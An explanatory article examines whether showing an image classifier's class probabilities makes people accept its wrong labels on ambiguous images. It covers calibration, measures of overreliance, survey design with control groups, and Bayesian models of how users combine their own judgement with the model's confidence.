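# Whether showing a model's probabilities makes people accept wrong labels for ambiguous images

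## Class probabilities, ambiguous images and overtrust

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "rabbit". Most classifiers also compute a *class probability* for every label, which is a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers sum to 1. The class probability of the chosen label is the *model confidence*. A designer can show only the label (a *label-only display*) or print one or all of the probabilities beside it. Designers usually print them to help people catch the classifier's errors.

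Suppose someone photographs a small dog under a hedge at dusk, and a classifier labels the image "cat". A second person, who never saw the animal, has to decide whether to accept that label. One version of the app shows only "cat", and another shows "cat, 58%". The percentage could help by showing that there is a 42% chance the animal is something else. It could also lead to a wrong decision, because a person who can't tell whether the animal is a cat or a dog may accept "cat" on seeing a probability above one half.

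People accept some wrong labels whatever the display, so the question is whether showing probabilities makes them accept more. A 2021 online survey, *Exploring the impact of classification probabilities on users trust*, examined this by asking people whether they agreed with a classification before and after they saw the class probabilities.

### From scores to class probabilities

The last layer of a neural network classifier produces one raw score per label, and the scores can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into class probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results:

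*p*(label) = *e*^(score of that label) ÷ sum of *e*^(score) over all labels

If the photograph taken at dusk gets scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.6 for dog and −1.0 for rabbit, the calculation runs as follows.

| Label | Score | *e*^score | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.58 |
| Dog | 1.6 | 4.95 | 0.39 |
| Rabbit | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Sum | | 12.71 | 1.00 |

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. Cat leads dog by 0.4, so its probability is *e*^0.4, or about 1.5, times as large, and adding 10 to every score would change nothing. As a result, a photograph of a teapot would also get three probabilities summing to 1, although none of the labels fits it. Wider gaps push the probabilities apart. Doubling all three scores gives about 0.69, 0.31 and less than 0.01, and cat still ranks first. Two networks that rank the labels identically can therefore show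 quite different percentages, and the formula doesn't guarantee that labels with a confidence of 0.58 are right 58% of the time.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it labels 100 images with a confidence of 0.7 each and 70 of the labels are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident, and a person who reads "70%" literally will expect it to be right more often than it is. Calibration is a property of groups of images, though. Even when the classifier is calibrated, 30 of the 100 labels are wrong, and a person can't use the confidence to pick them out because it is the same for all 100.

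Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *Classifier calibration*, a survey of the methods, that some researchers check only the probability of the top label, which is a much weaker condition than calibration of all the class probabilities. For the dusk photograph, the weaker condition requires that labels with a model confidence of 0.58 be right about 58% of the time. The stronger condition requires that, among images given probabilities of 0.58 for cat, 0.39 for dog and 0.03 for rabbit, about 58% show cats, 39% dogs and 3% rabbits. If a display prints "dog, 39%" under "cat, 58%", people can take both figures at face value only if the model meets the stronger condition.

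A classifier can also be well calibrated over a whole test set but poorly calibrated on the ambiguous images. Suppose that 50 of the 100 images above are clear and 50 are ambiguous, and that the classifier labels 45 of the clear ones and 25 of the ambiguous ones correctly. It is still right on 70 of the 100 images, but the ambiguous images labeled with 70% probability are right only half the time. Measurements are needed to tell whether real classifiers are overconfident on ambiguous images in this way.

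### Where ambiguity comes from

An image is ambiguous if informed people could reasonably assign it to more than one class. It may have features of two classes, it may be too degraded to show the features that would settle its class, or the people who supplied its reference label (the label a study counts as correct) may have disagreed. These sources of ambiguity can overlap, but what a "wrong" label means depends on which are present.

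A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 fits two classes. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2023), in *Generating and detecting true ambiguity*, define an image as truly ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero. These probabilities depend on the image and the task, not on any particular classifier. A classifier can be unsure even about a clear image. Weiss and colleagues ran an ordinary classifier on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and inspected the 300 for which its class probabilities were most spread out. They judged only 18 to be potentially ambiguous. Some of the other 282 were not valid digits, and some were clear digits that the classifier handled badly. A researcher who selects images by low model confidence may therefore collect mostly images that are not truly ambiguous.

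Since truly ambiguous images are rare in the standard collections, Weiss and colleagues built a tool, AmbiGuess, to make them. It uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild the image from them. AmbiGuess trains each autoencoder on only two classes, such as the digits 0 and 7, and pushes the compressed zeros into one region and the compressed sevens into another, with a gap between them. Images rebuilt from points in the gap have features of both digits. Another network, trained alongside the autoencoder, estimates how strongly each point belongs to each class, and these estimates, scaled to sum to 1, become the image's label. For testing, the team kept only images whose two class probabilities differed by at most 0.25, so neither class had a probability above about 0.63.

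The result was 10,000 test images of digits and 10,000 of clothing in the style of the Fashion-MNIST collection. Classifiers that had seen similar ambiguous images in training picked the more probable class for only 53% of the digits, but ranked it among their top two labels for 98%. For clothing, the figures were 51% and 94%. On ordinary digits, the classifiers picked the right class 97% of the time. They therefore could not reliably separate the two intended classes in the ambiguous images, as should be the case. The evidence that people find the images ambiguous is thinner. The team inspected 300 random images from each set and judged few of the digits to be bad. They noted that realistic ambiguity is impossible between most pairs of clothing classes (a cross between a shoe and a bag is just an overlay of two pictures). They left a proper experiment with human viewers to future work.

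Ambiguous-MNIST, an earlier set, contains digits generated in a similar way but then filtered by a classifier's uncertainty. Weiss and colleagues found that 37% of its supposedly ambiguous images had unambiguous labels. For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), researchers collected people's own uncertainty about digits from MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST, after removing 1,392 duplicates from the latter. A study of human acceptance would ideally use images with this kind of human annotation.

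Blur, darkness, low resolution or a bad crop removes information, but it makes an image ambiguous only if that information was needed to tell the classes apart. A dog in light rain is still obviously a dog. Weiss and colleagues illustrate the distinction with ultrasound scans. A classifier trained on few scans with implants may fail on one, but a human expert can still label it. A scan with too little information to decide whether the patient has cancer is ambiguous for the expert too.

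Disputed reference labels arise when annotators disagree about an image and the dataset keeps only one answer. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) gives the example of an animal photograph that one person might reasonably call a cat and another a dog; a majority vote removes this disagreement before training begins. The same happens in object detection, where a system has to find objects in a scene as well as name them. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that when a crowd labeled objects again, the most popular class sometimes received only 50% to 80% of the probability, while the original dataset recorded a single class as certain. Researchers long treated such disagreement as noise. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) traces that approach to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene for estimating one true label from several annotators,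 and contrasts it with later work such as the full distributions of human answers that Peterson and colleagues published in 2019 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

Calling a label "wrong" means more when the reference label records a fact than when it reflects divided opinion. MNIST labels come from the writing process, so there is a fact about which digit the writer intended, even if no viewer could recover it. The blurred dog also has a correct label, which its owner can confirm. A disputed label is based only on the judgements of informed people, who disagree. *Learning from Ambiguous Data with Hard Labels* (2025) models the recorded label as a single random draw from the distribution of plausible labels. Under that assumption, if informed people split 60 to 40 between cat and dog, the recorded label will be "dog" for 40% of such images. A classifier that always outputs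 "cat", the best single answer, will be "wrong" on those images, and so will everyone who accepts its label. A study that counts those acceptances as failures of judgement is partly measuring randomness in its reference labels. For AmbiGuess images, a study has to set the right answer by convention, because no writer intended either digit.

### Overtrust, overreliance and appropriate trust

When an image has a fixed reference label, a person who sees a classifier's label can end up in one of four positions. *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) sets these out as a grid for an experiment in which 33 people classified leaf images with help from a classifier that was right 71% of the time.

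| | Label is right | Label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts it** | Appropriate trust | Overtrust |
| **Person rejects it** | Undertrust | Appropriate trust |

The grid is convenient because a researcher can fill it in from people's answers alone, but it describes behaviour with words for an attitude. *Overreliance* is the behaviour of adopting a model's wrong label. *Overtrust* is trusting a model more than its reliability on the case at hand warrants, and researchers usually infer it from overreliance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a paper mainly about language models, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that the two do not rise and fall together. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of its accuracy. A bored participant who clicks "accept" on every leaf overrelies on the classifier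 but may not trust it at all.

Researchers have not settled on definitions of appropriate trust and overtrust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covered 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022, on tasks from automated driving to medical classification, and found "no uniform understanding" of appropriate trust. Some papers define it as a match between how well people think a system performs and how well it does perform. Others refer to justified beliefs about the system's dispositions, and one equates it with the accuracy of people's final decisions. The review proposes calling trust appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness, which makes overtrust a belief that is too high. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (2026), an attention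 experiment with simulated AI classifications of abstract shapes, still reports that no unified definition exists. It uses "overtrust" to describe a behaviour, relying on AI when the AI is incorrect.

The choice of definition matters for ambiguous images because accepting a wrong label can be sensible there. Suppose the 58% for "cat" is well calibrated, and a person looking at the photograph alone could do no better than a coin toss between cat and dog. Accepting "cat" is then the better bet, but it will still be wrong 42% of the time. The grid counts each of those cases as overtrust, even though the person trusted the classifier as much as its accuracy warranted. Real overtrust would be treating the label as 90% certain. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes this as the difference between outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether each accepted answer was right, and strategy-graded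 reliance, which depends on whether the person's policy was good. It recommends using the strategy-graded definition or dropping the term "appropriate reliance" altogether. In its example, two imaginary users face a classification task with 1,000 possible classes, and both can tell perfectly when the AI is correct. Both score near-perfectly on outcomes, but their different strategies give one 82% accuracy and the other 55%. Rejecting a wrong label counts as a success in the grid even if the person then picks another wrong one.

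A single accepted error is weak evidence of overtrust. A pattern of such errors across many images is better evidence, especially when the researcher knows how accurate the model is on similar images and how accurate people are without it.

### Four ways to measure acceptance

Studies in this area use several measures that sound alike but can give different results. The simplest is stated agreement, where the person sees the image and the label together and reports whether they agree. For adoption, the person gives a final answer of their own, and the researcher checks whether it matches the model's label. For switching, the researcher records a first answer before showing the label, then counts how many people change their answer to match it. Rated trust comes from a questionnaire, with items such as how reliable the system seems.

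*Wrong-label acceptance* is the share of a model's wrong labels that people agree with or adopt. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a flaw in using it to measure reliance, which is that it counts people who already thought the same as the model along with people who followed it. For example, 100 people might see the dusk photograph and write down a first answer, with 40 choosing cat and 60 choosing dog, the right answer. They then see the label "cat", and 55 give cat as their final answer, the original 40 plus 15 who switched. Wrong-label acceptance is 55%, but only 15 of the 60 people who began with the right answer, or 25%, gave it up because of the model.

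Whether the other 40 overrelied depends on the definition used. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on reliance, compares the definitions. Under the older "traditional" view, everyone who ends up with the model's wrong label has overrelied, which includes all 55. Under a newer view, only cases in which the person's first answer and the model's label differed in correctness are considered, which leaves the 15. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also uses the narrower definition, in which overreliance means changing a correct first answer after receiving wrong advice. The gap between the two counts is likely to be large on ambiguous images, since many people will choose the model's wrong label unaided when an image fits two classes.

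Recording a participant's first answer makes the narrower count possible, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis recorded one. This makes the task somewhat less realistic, because a person using a recognition app normally sees the photograph and the label together, without answering first.

Rated trust is the least direct measure of whether people accept wrong labels. Mehrotra and colleagues found that about 40% of the papers they reviewed relied on people's own reports, about 26% on behaviour and about 20% on both. Questionnaires capture trust as a belief better than clicks do, but it is hard to say whether 5 out of 7 on a trust scale is too much for a classifier that is right 71% of the time. Ratings can also differ from behaviour, as both that review and *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* note from earlier studies. Finding that probabilities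 raise rated trust therefore does not show that they make anyone accept a wrong label.

### The comparison that would answer the question

The effect of showing probabilities is a difference between two rates, both taken on the same ambiguous images:

effect = wrong-label acceptance with probabilities − wrong-label acceptance with the label alone

Suppose 55% of people accept the wrong label "cat" for the dusk photograph when they see only the label. If 62% accept it when they also see "58%", showing the probability has increased acceptance of the error by 7 percentage points. If 48% accept it, showing the probability has reduced acceptance by 7 points, as the designers hoped. The 62% figure alone doesn't show whether the probability increased or reduced acceptance, because that depends on how many people accept the label without it.

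Subtracting one group's agreement rate from the other's also removes much of the problem with measuring agreement. If people are randomly assigned to a display, each group should contain about the same share who would have said "cat" anyway, and those people largely cancel out. So although agreement alone is a poor measure of how much people rely on a model, the difference in agreement is a reasonable measure of what the probabilities add. Showing the same people both displays in turn is riskier, because they see the picture again before their second answer, and a second look can change their minds even without the probabilities. Using different images for the two displays would be worse still, since one set might be harder. Averaging over clear and ambiguous images could hide the effect entirely, because few people will accept "cat" for a sharp photograph of a dog on either display.

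It helps to do the same subtraction for ambiguous images that the model labels correctly. If probabilities raise acceptance of wrong labels from 50% to 60% and of right labels from 70% to 80%, people are accepting more labels of both kinds but are no better at telling them apart. If acceptance of right labels rises to 80% while acceptance of wrong ones falls to 40%, the probabilities have helped people discriminate. When an image's reference label is disputed, the subtraction still shows how much the probabilities move people towards the model's answer, but whether that movement is an error depends on which annotators' labels the study used as the reference.

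## The two studies that asked the question directly

Lopes, Ribeiro and colleagues at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro ran an online survey for *Exploring the impact of classification probabilities on users' trust in ambiguous instances* (2021). Participants rated their agreement with a model's label before and after seeing its class probabilities. On ambiguous instances, participants agreed more with the model's incorrect labels than with its correct ones.

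The group called the higher agreement with incorrect labels surprising and wrote that it needed further analysis. One would expect the reverse, because even a faint impression of the right answer should make people more likely to agree with a correct label. The abstract gives the result in a single sentence, with no sample size, rating scale, statistical test or effect size. It is also unclear from the abstract whether the instances were images, and whether people agreed more with incorrect labels before seeing the probabilities, after seeing them, or both times.

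A year later the same five researchers published *Investigating the relationships between class probabilities and users' appropriate trust* (2022). The computer science bibliography dblp lists it on one author's page, *Dalai dos Santos Ribeiro*, as an article in volume 72 of the *Journal of Computer Languages*. The full title specifies ambiguous images in computer vision and refers to "appropriate trust", where the 2021 title had only "trust". The listing shows what the group studied next, but not whether the 2021 pattern appeared again.

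### What the 2021 result compares

When respondents rate both right and wrong labels, before and after seeing the model's probabilities, the survey produces four levels of agreement. The 2021 result compares agreement with wrong labels to agreement with right ones. Measuring the effect of showing probabilities would require comparing the first and second ratings of the same wrong labels. The table shows the percentage of respondents who agreed with the model's label in three invented surveys of ambiguous images.

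| Invented survey | Wrong labels, before | Wrong labels, after | Right labels, before | Right labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 52% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 68% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

In all three surveys, respondents agreed more with wrong labels than with right ones, before and after seeing the model's probabilities. Agreement with wrong labels didn't change in survey A, rose by 8 percentage points in B and fell by 8 in C. The sentence in the 2021 abstract would be true of any of these surveys, so readers can't tell from it whether agreement with wrong labels rose, fell or stayed the same.

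We also can't guess the direction of the effect from studies of other kinds of added information, because their results differ. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), people rated wrong labels for handwritten digits as more correct when they saw explanations based on examples. But in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), people who saw the features behind an image's label resisted wrong labels better than people who saw only the label.

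Higher average agreement with a label also doesn't mean that more people accept it. Suppose ten people rate a wrong label and a right label from 1 to 5, where 4 and 5 mean agreement. For the wrong label, six choose 3 and four choose 5, which averages 3.8. For the right label, six choose 4 and four choose 3, which averages 3.6. Only four people agree with the wrong label, compared with six for the right one. A survey could therefore find higher average agreement with wrong labels even though fewer people would accept them in practice.

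### Images that resemble the wrong class

People may agree with a wrong label because the image looks like the wrong class. In an invented example, a photograph shows a reddish dog partly hidden in long grass, and 70% of people who see it without a label would call it a fox. A classifier also labels it "fox", and 70% of people agree. A second photograph shows a grey dog in fog, which half of people would call a dog and half a wolf. The classifier correctly labels it "dog", and 50% agree. Agreement is 20 percentage points higher for the wrong label than for the right one, although neither the classifier nor its probabilities changed anyone's mind.

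This image-selection objection applies to any comparison between one set of images with wrong labels and another with right ones. It matters especially for ambiguous images, because a classifier may mislabel the same pictures that people do. The problem is smaller for clear images, since few people would call a sharp photograph of a dog a fox.

The objection doesn't fully explain the 2021 result, though. In a large collection, half the ambiguous images might look like their true class to 70% of people, and the other half like a wrong class to 70%. A classifier that always picks the class most people would pick would be right on the first half and wrong on the second, and 70% of people would agree with it on both. So when people and classifiers make the same mistakes, right labels can lose their usual advantage. For people to accept wrong labels more often than right ones, the wrongly labeled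 images must also look like their labels to more people than the correctly labeled images do.

That could easily happen by chance in a small set. Suppose a survey uses five images that the classifier labels correctly and five that it labels wrongly. For nine of the images, 60% of people would choose the classifier's label unaided. For the tenth, which is one of the wrongly labeled images, 90% would. Average agreement is then 60% for right labels and 66% for wrong ones, and a single image has produced the whole gap. Surveying thousands more people would measure the 6-point gap more precisely, but finding out whether it holds for other images would require adding more images.

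A researcher might also create the imbalance by choosing believable errors. Asking whether a dog in the grass is a bus would reveal little about ambiguity, so the natural choice is an error such as "fox". Heuer and Breiter (2020), in *More Than Accuracy*, give some reason to think this choice matters. They showed people with a machine learning background three visualizations of three object-recognition systems of differing accuracy, and interviewed them about trust and reliance. The participants considered an error less severe when the wrong label was close in meaning to the right one. They also preferred to see the probabilities. However, people can consider an error less severe without being fooled by it, and they can prefer a display that doesn't improve their decisions.

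The displayed probabilities may also differ between the two sets. If the model's confidence was around 80% for the wrong labels and 55% for the right ones, respondents who simply followed the percentages would agree more with the wrong labels. The probabilities would then be influencing people, but only because the wrong labels had higher numbers. The researcher would need to match the two sets on model confidence to see whether people respond differently to right and wrong labels with the same percentage.

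The sets should also match on how people see the images unaided. *Ambiguous Images with Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) provides SQUID-E, a dataset of noisy images taken from videos. Every image has a reference label, and the test images also have human judgements of uncertainty. A researcher could use these judgements to pair each wrongly labeled image with a correctly labeled one that people find equally uncertain. The researcher would also need to know which class people favoured, because people may be equally unsure about two images but lean towards the true class for one and away from it for the other.

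Another solution is to record each person's unaided answer and count only the changes. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes a way to do this for any classification task. Participants classified items alone in the first block and with the system in the second. The researchers treated a switch from the correct label to the system's wrong label as a sign of trust, and the reverse switch as a sign of mistrust. They divided the number of switches by the number of opportunities to make them, because a highly accurate classifier gives people few chances to accept a wrong label.

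Suppose that 6 of the 30 people who didn't call the dog in the grass a fox unaided switch to "fox" after seeing the label, so that 76% of people now agree with the classifier. Those 6 switches show the influence of the label. To measure the influence of the probabilities, people have to answer a third time, after the display changes from "fox" to "fox, 52%". Perhaps 3 more people switch to "fox", while 5 who had accepted it switch to "dog" because the figure is low. Acceptance of the wrong label falls from 76% to 74%, so the probability has helped slightly overall, even though it misled 3 people.

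### What asking twice gains

The before-and-after comparison in the 2021 survey largely avoids the image-selection objection. Each person rates the same photograph twice, so someone who thinks the dog looks like a fox will probably agree with the label "fox" both times. Subtracting the first rating from the second removes that person's initial view. The objection weakens the reported comparison between wrong and right labels much more than it would weaken a change in agreement with wrong labels.

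Asking twice also makes the estimate more precise, because people differ in how readily they agree with anything. Suppose people rate their agreement from 0 to 100, the ratings have a standard deviation of 25, and each person's two ratings have a correlation of 0.8. If 100 people rate a label twice, the standard error of the average change (roughly how far chance alone would typically move it) is:

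25 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8) ÷ 100) ≈ 1.6 points

If one group of 100 people sees the label alone and a different group of 100 sees the probabilities too, the standard error of the difference between them is:

25 × √(2 ÷ 100) ≈ 3.5 points

The second design would need 1,000 people, 500 per group, to match the precision of the first with 100. This is a strong practical reason to ask the same people twice, especially if the expected effect is only a few points.

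### Why the second answer needs a control group

The change in agreement between the two ratings combines the effect of the probabilities with other influences. By the second rating, respondents have looked at the photograph for longer and may have noticed a pointed ear or a collar. Some will take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. Others will guess that the researcher expects the new information to matter and will change their rating to oblige. But people who want to appear consistent will keep their first answer even when the percentage has given them doubts.

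*Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) reports a study in which participants rated their confidence in a classifier's label for a skin image before and after seeing an explanation. The explanation came from ABELE, a method that shows exemplars, which the classifier would put in the same class, and counter-exemplars, which it would put in a different one. Confidence rose significantly on every question except one. The rise could have come from the examples or from further thought about the same picture. The exception is weak evidence that repetition wasn't the whole cause, since a general habit of giving higher second ratings should have affected every question.

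In the same study, more educated participants began with lower confidence and became notably more confident after the explanations. The researchers suggested a possible link to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of less skilled people to overestimate their ability. But the larger increase need not mean that the explanations persuaded them more, because people who start lower on a scale with a fixed top have more room to rise.

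To isolate the effect of showing the probabilities, a researcher needs to randomly assign some people to a second group that rates the same labels twice without seeing the probabilities. The following invented figures give the percentage of people who accept a wrong label.

| Group | First answer | Second answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees probabilities before the second answer | 55% | 65% | +10 points |
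| Sees only the label both times | 55% | 62% | +7 points |

The effect of the probabilities is the change in the first group minus the change in the control group, or 10 − 7 = 3 points. Without the control group, the researcher would have reported an effect of 10 points.

The correction can also enlarge or reverse an effect. If a second look helped the control group find the right answer, and its acceptance of the wrong label fell from 55% to 51%, the effect of the probabilities would be 10 − (−4) = 14 points. If the control group's acceptance rose from 55% to 68%, the effect would be 10 − 13 = −3 points. The probabilities would then have reduced acceptance of the wrong label, even though acceptance rose among the people who saw them. The 2021 abstract mentions no group who answered twice without seeing the probabilities, so even a large rise in agreement after the probabilities appeared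 would be hard to interpret.

Adding the control group loses some of the precision gained by asking twice, because the researcher now subtracts one uncertain change from another. With 100 people in each group and the same assumptions as before, the standard error is about 2.2 points, compared with 3.5 points from asking two groups of 100 only once. Asking twice is more precise only if the correlation between people's two ratings is above 0.5.

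The control group should wait as long as the group that sees the percentages and receive the same invitation to look again, with the label repeated where the percentages would have been. If one group is invited to reconsider and the other is only asked the same question again, the invitation itself might produce a difference.

Even with a well-matched control group, respondents in a before-and-after survey have already chosen an answer when they see the percentage. If they are reluctant to change it, the percentage may influence them less than if they had seen it from the start. Randomly assigning people to one display and asking them once avoids this problem but requires more participants.

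## When a displayed probability should make people accept a wrong label

A displayed probability makes a wrong label more convincing only if it is higher than the person's own estimate of how often the classifier is right. Someone who sees only "cat" still has a rough estimate in mind. When they see "cat, 58%", the 58% replaces it.

### A model of a sensible user

Suppose there are two equally common classes, cat and dog. A person looks at a photograph and forms a belief *u*, the probability that the classifier's label is right judging by the picture alone. The classifier gives its label a probability *p*. The easiest way to combine the two is to use odds, meaning the probability that the label is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. If the person's evidence and the classifier's are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds:

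final odds = *u*/(1 − *u*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Dividing the final odds by one plus the final odds converts them back to a probability. A sensible person accepts the label if this probability is above 0.5, which happens whenever *p* is greater than 1 − *u*.

A person who sees only the label doesn't know *p*, so they have to use *a* instead, the accuracy they assume the classifier has on images like this one. The table shows what happens to two people who lean slightly against the label, with *u* = 0.4 and therefore odds of 0.67.

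| Person | Display | Figure used | Final odds | Final belief | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes *a* = 0.9 | Label alone | 0.9 | 0.67 × 9 = 6 | 0.86 | Accept |
| Assumes *a* = 0.9 | Label and 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.67 × 1.22 = 0.81 | 0.45 | Reject |
| Assumes *a* = 0.55 | Label alone | 0.55 | 0.67 × 1.22 = 0.81 | 0.45 | Reject |
| Assumes *a* = 0.55 | Label and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.67 × 9 = 6 | 0.86 | Accept |

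If the label is wrong, the first person avoids an error by seeing the probability, while the second, a sceptic, makes one because of it. Showing *p* strengthens belief in the label only when *p* exceeds *a*, and even then it may not change the decision. If the first person saw 0.95, their belief would rise from 0.86 to 0.93, but they would have accepted the label anyway. The decision changes only if 1 − *u* lies between *a* and *p*.

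*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), an experiment without images, found behaviour that fits this account. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Without confidence scores, they trusted the AI about equally on every kind of trial, as they would if they assumed its accuracy was constant. With the scores, they trusted it more than this when its confidence was above 80% and seemed to trust it less when its confidence was below 60%. That would put *a* between 0.6 and 0.8. They also switched to the AI's predictions more often overall when they saw the scores, but those switches were to both right and wrong predictions.

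### Who changes their mind

The value of *u* varies from person to person. Suppose ten people see the dog photographed at dusk with the wrong label "cat", and their values of *u* are 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.47, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. If they all assume an accuracy of 0.8, the nine people with *u* above 0.2 accept the label. If they see "cat, 58%", only the five with *u* above 0.42 accept it, so wrong-label acceptance falls from 90% to 50%. If they instead assume an accuracy of 0.58 and see "cat, 80%", acceptance rises from 50% to 90%.

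For a sharp photograph of a dog, everyone's *u* might be below 0.05, so nobody would call it a cat after seeing either figure. For ambiguous images, the model predicts the direction of the effect only if *a* and *p* are known.

The model also implies a limit on how much showing a probability can help. With two classes, the label a classifier chooses always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the probability is never evidence against that label. Anyone who already leans towards the wrong label will therefore accept it on either display. In the group above, this applies to the three people with *u* above 0.5, so the probability can only help people who doubted the label.

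With more classes, the person's decision can depend on whether the display shows every class probability or only the top one. The person now multiplies their own probability for each class by the classifier's and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose they think the animal is a cat with probability 0.35, a dog with probability 0.60 and a rabbit with probability 0.05. If they see the classifier's full list of 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03, their probabilities become 0.46 for cat and 0.53 for dog, and they reject "cat". If they see only "cat, 58%" and imagine the other 42% split evenly between dog and rabbit, their probability for cat becomes 0.60 and they accept it. The shorter display doesn't show that almost all the remaining probability belongs to dog, the class they favoured.

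### Evidence counted twice

Multiplying the odds is valid only if the two sources of evidence are independent. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) uses Bayes' rule to combine a person's label with a classifier's calibrated probabilities, assuming that the two are independent once the true class is known. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) notes that the method depends on this assumption.

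A blurred photograph can easily mislead a person and a classifier in the same way. If a shadow makes a dog's ear look pointed, both may take it for a cat's ear. The classifier's "cat" then adds little to what the person has already noticed, so someone who multiplies their own odds by the classifier's counts the ear twice.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out how much to discount the shared evidence. They treat evidence as a collection of cues, such as the ear, and define the overlap λ as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If both are equally capable, a rational person raises each side's odds to the power 1/(1 + λ) before multiplying. Suppose the person and the classifier each give "cat" a probability of 0.7:

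| Overlap λ | Power | Combined belief in "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shared cues) | 1 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 1 (the same cues) | 0.5 | 0.70 |

When the person and the classifier use identical cues, the classifier's output adds no information, so the person's belief should stay at 0.7. Someone who ignores the overlap will arrive at 0.84 however large the overlap is.

In this balanced case, double counting makes people too certain but doesn't change whether they accept the label, because the same discount applies to both sides. Double counting can change the decision when the classifier uses less of the evidence than the person does. Suppose someone notices the pointed ear, a collar and a dog's muzzle, and puts "cat" at 0.4. The classifier detects only the ear and gives "cat" a probability of 0.7. The person has already taken the ear into account, so they should stay at 0.4 and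 reject the label. If they treat the 0.7 as new evidence, they reach 0.61 and accept it.

An earlier paper from the same group, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a doctor who doesn't realise that an AI recommendation already reflects key test results, and so counts those results twice. The paper shows that an informative AI signal can make decisions worse for people who neglect this overlap, but not for people who combine the evidence correctly. According to Kong and colleagues, a person who neglects overlap and gives the AI full weight is at risk when they already have more than half of the AI's cues and the AI is too weak to make up for the overlap.

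The predicted loss is small, though. If the overlap is 90%, their formula gives an accuracy of about 75% for a person who would be right 76% of the time alone and uses a model that is right 67% of the time. This average covers all cases, and the harm could be greater on images where the shared cues mislead.

A person who sees only the label can still double count by using *a*. Showing *p* makes the error worse when *p* is higher than *a*. That will often happen on misleading images if the features that fool people also make the classifier confident.

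People may also give a model's evidence too little weight. Kong and colleagues tested their theory on 2,199 answers to multiple-choice text questions from 315 workers, who answered alone and then again after seeing a response from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, but the workers gave the AI's evidence only about 0.285 of the weight a rational person would give it. If people discounted a displayed probability by the same factor, someone with *u* = 0.4 would need to see about 0.81 before accepting a label, compared with 0.6 in the basic model. The estimated overlap was low, at about 13% for Llama and 7% for GPT-4o. The study didn't include images, and two viewers of the same blurred photograph may well share more.

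### Why sensible people accept a calibrated model's errors

Accepting a wrong label can be sensible even without double counting, as with the calibrated 58% for the dusk photograph. Suppose a calibrated classifier labels 100 images with a confidence of 0.7, and the person can't tell the two classes apart in any of them. If they accept every label, they will be right 70 times, and their wrong-label acceptance will be 100%. If they rejected 30 labels at random out of suspicion, they would accept only 21 of the 30 wrong labels on average. But they would also reject 21 right ones, and their accuracy would fall to 58%.

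How often a person should accept wrong labels depends on how accurately they label images on their own. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone should follow their own judgement over a displayed probability of 0.7, and will then agree with only 20% of the wrong labels. A rate of 60% would suggest too much trust in the model for this person and too little for the first.

Probabilities can even make a sensible person accept more wrong labels while improving their decisions. Suppose a calibrated classifier labels 160 images, half with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.55. Of its 44 wrong labels, 8 are in the first half and 36 in the second. A person who is right 75% of the time alone knows that the classifier's overall accuracy is 72.5%. If they see only the labels, they should rely on their own judgment for every image. If they also see the probabilities, they should accept all the labels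 at 0.9, including the 8 wrong ones, and rely on their own judgment for the rest.

| | Label alone | Label and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted at 0.9 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Wrong labels accepted at 0.55 | 9 of 36 | 9 of 36 |
| Wrong-label acceptance | 25% | 39% |
| Right decisions | 120 of 160 | 132 of 160 |

The person accepts six more wrong labels because of the probabilities, but they also accept 18 more right ones. So accepting more wrong labels isn't enough to show overtrust.

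All the extra errors in this example come from images labeled with high confidence. If the classifier's confidence is always close to 0.5 on ambiguous images, it will usually be below *a*, and showing it should reduce acceptance of wrong labels. Showing it is more likely to increase acceptance of wrong labels if the classifier is highly confident about images that could reasonably belong to either class.

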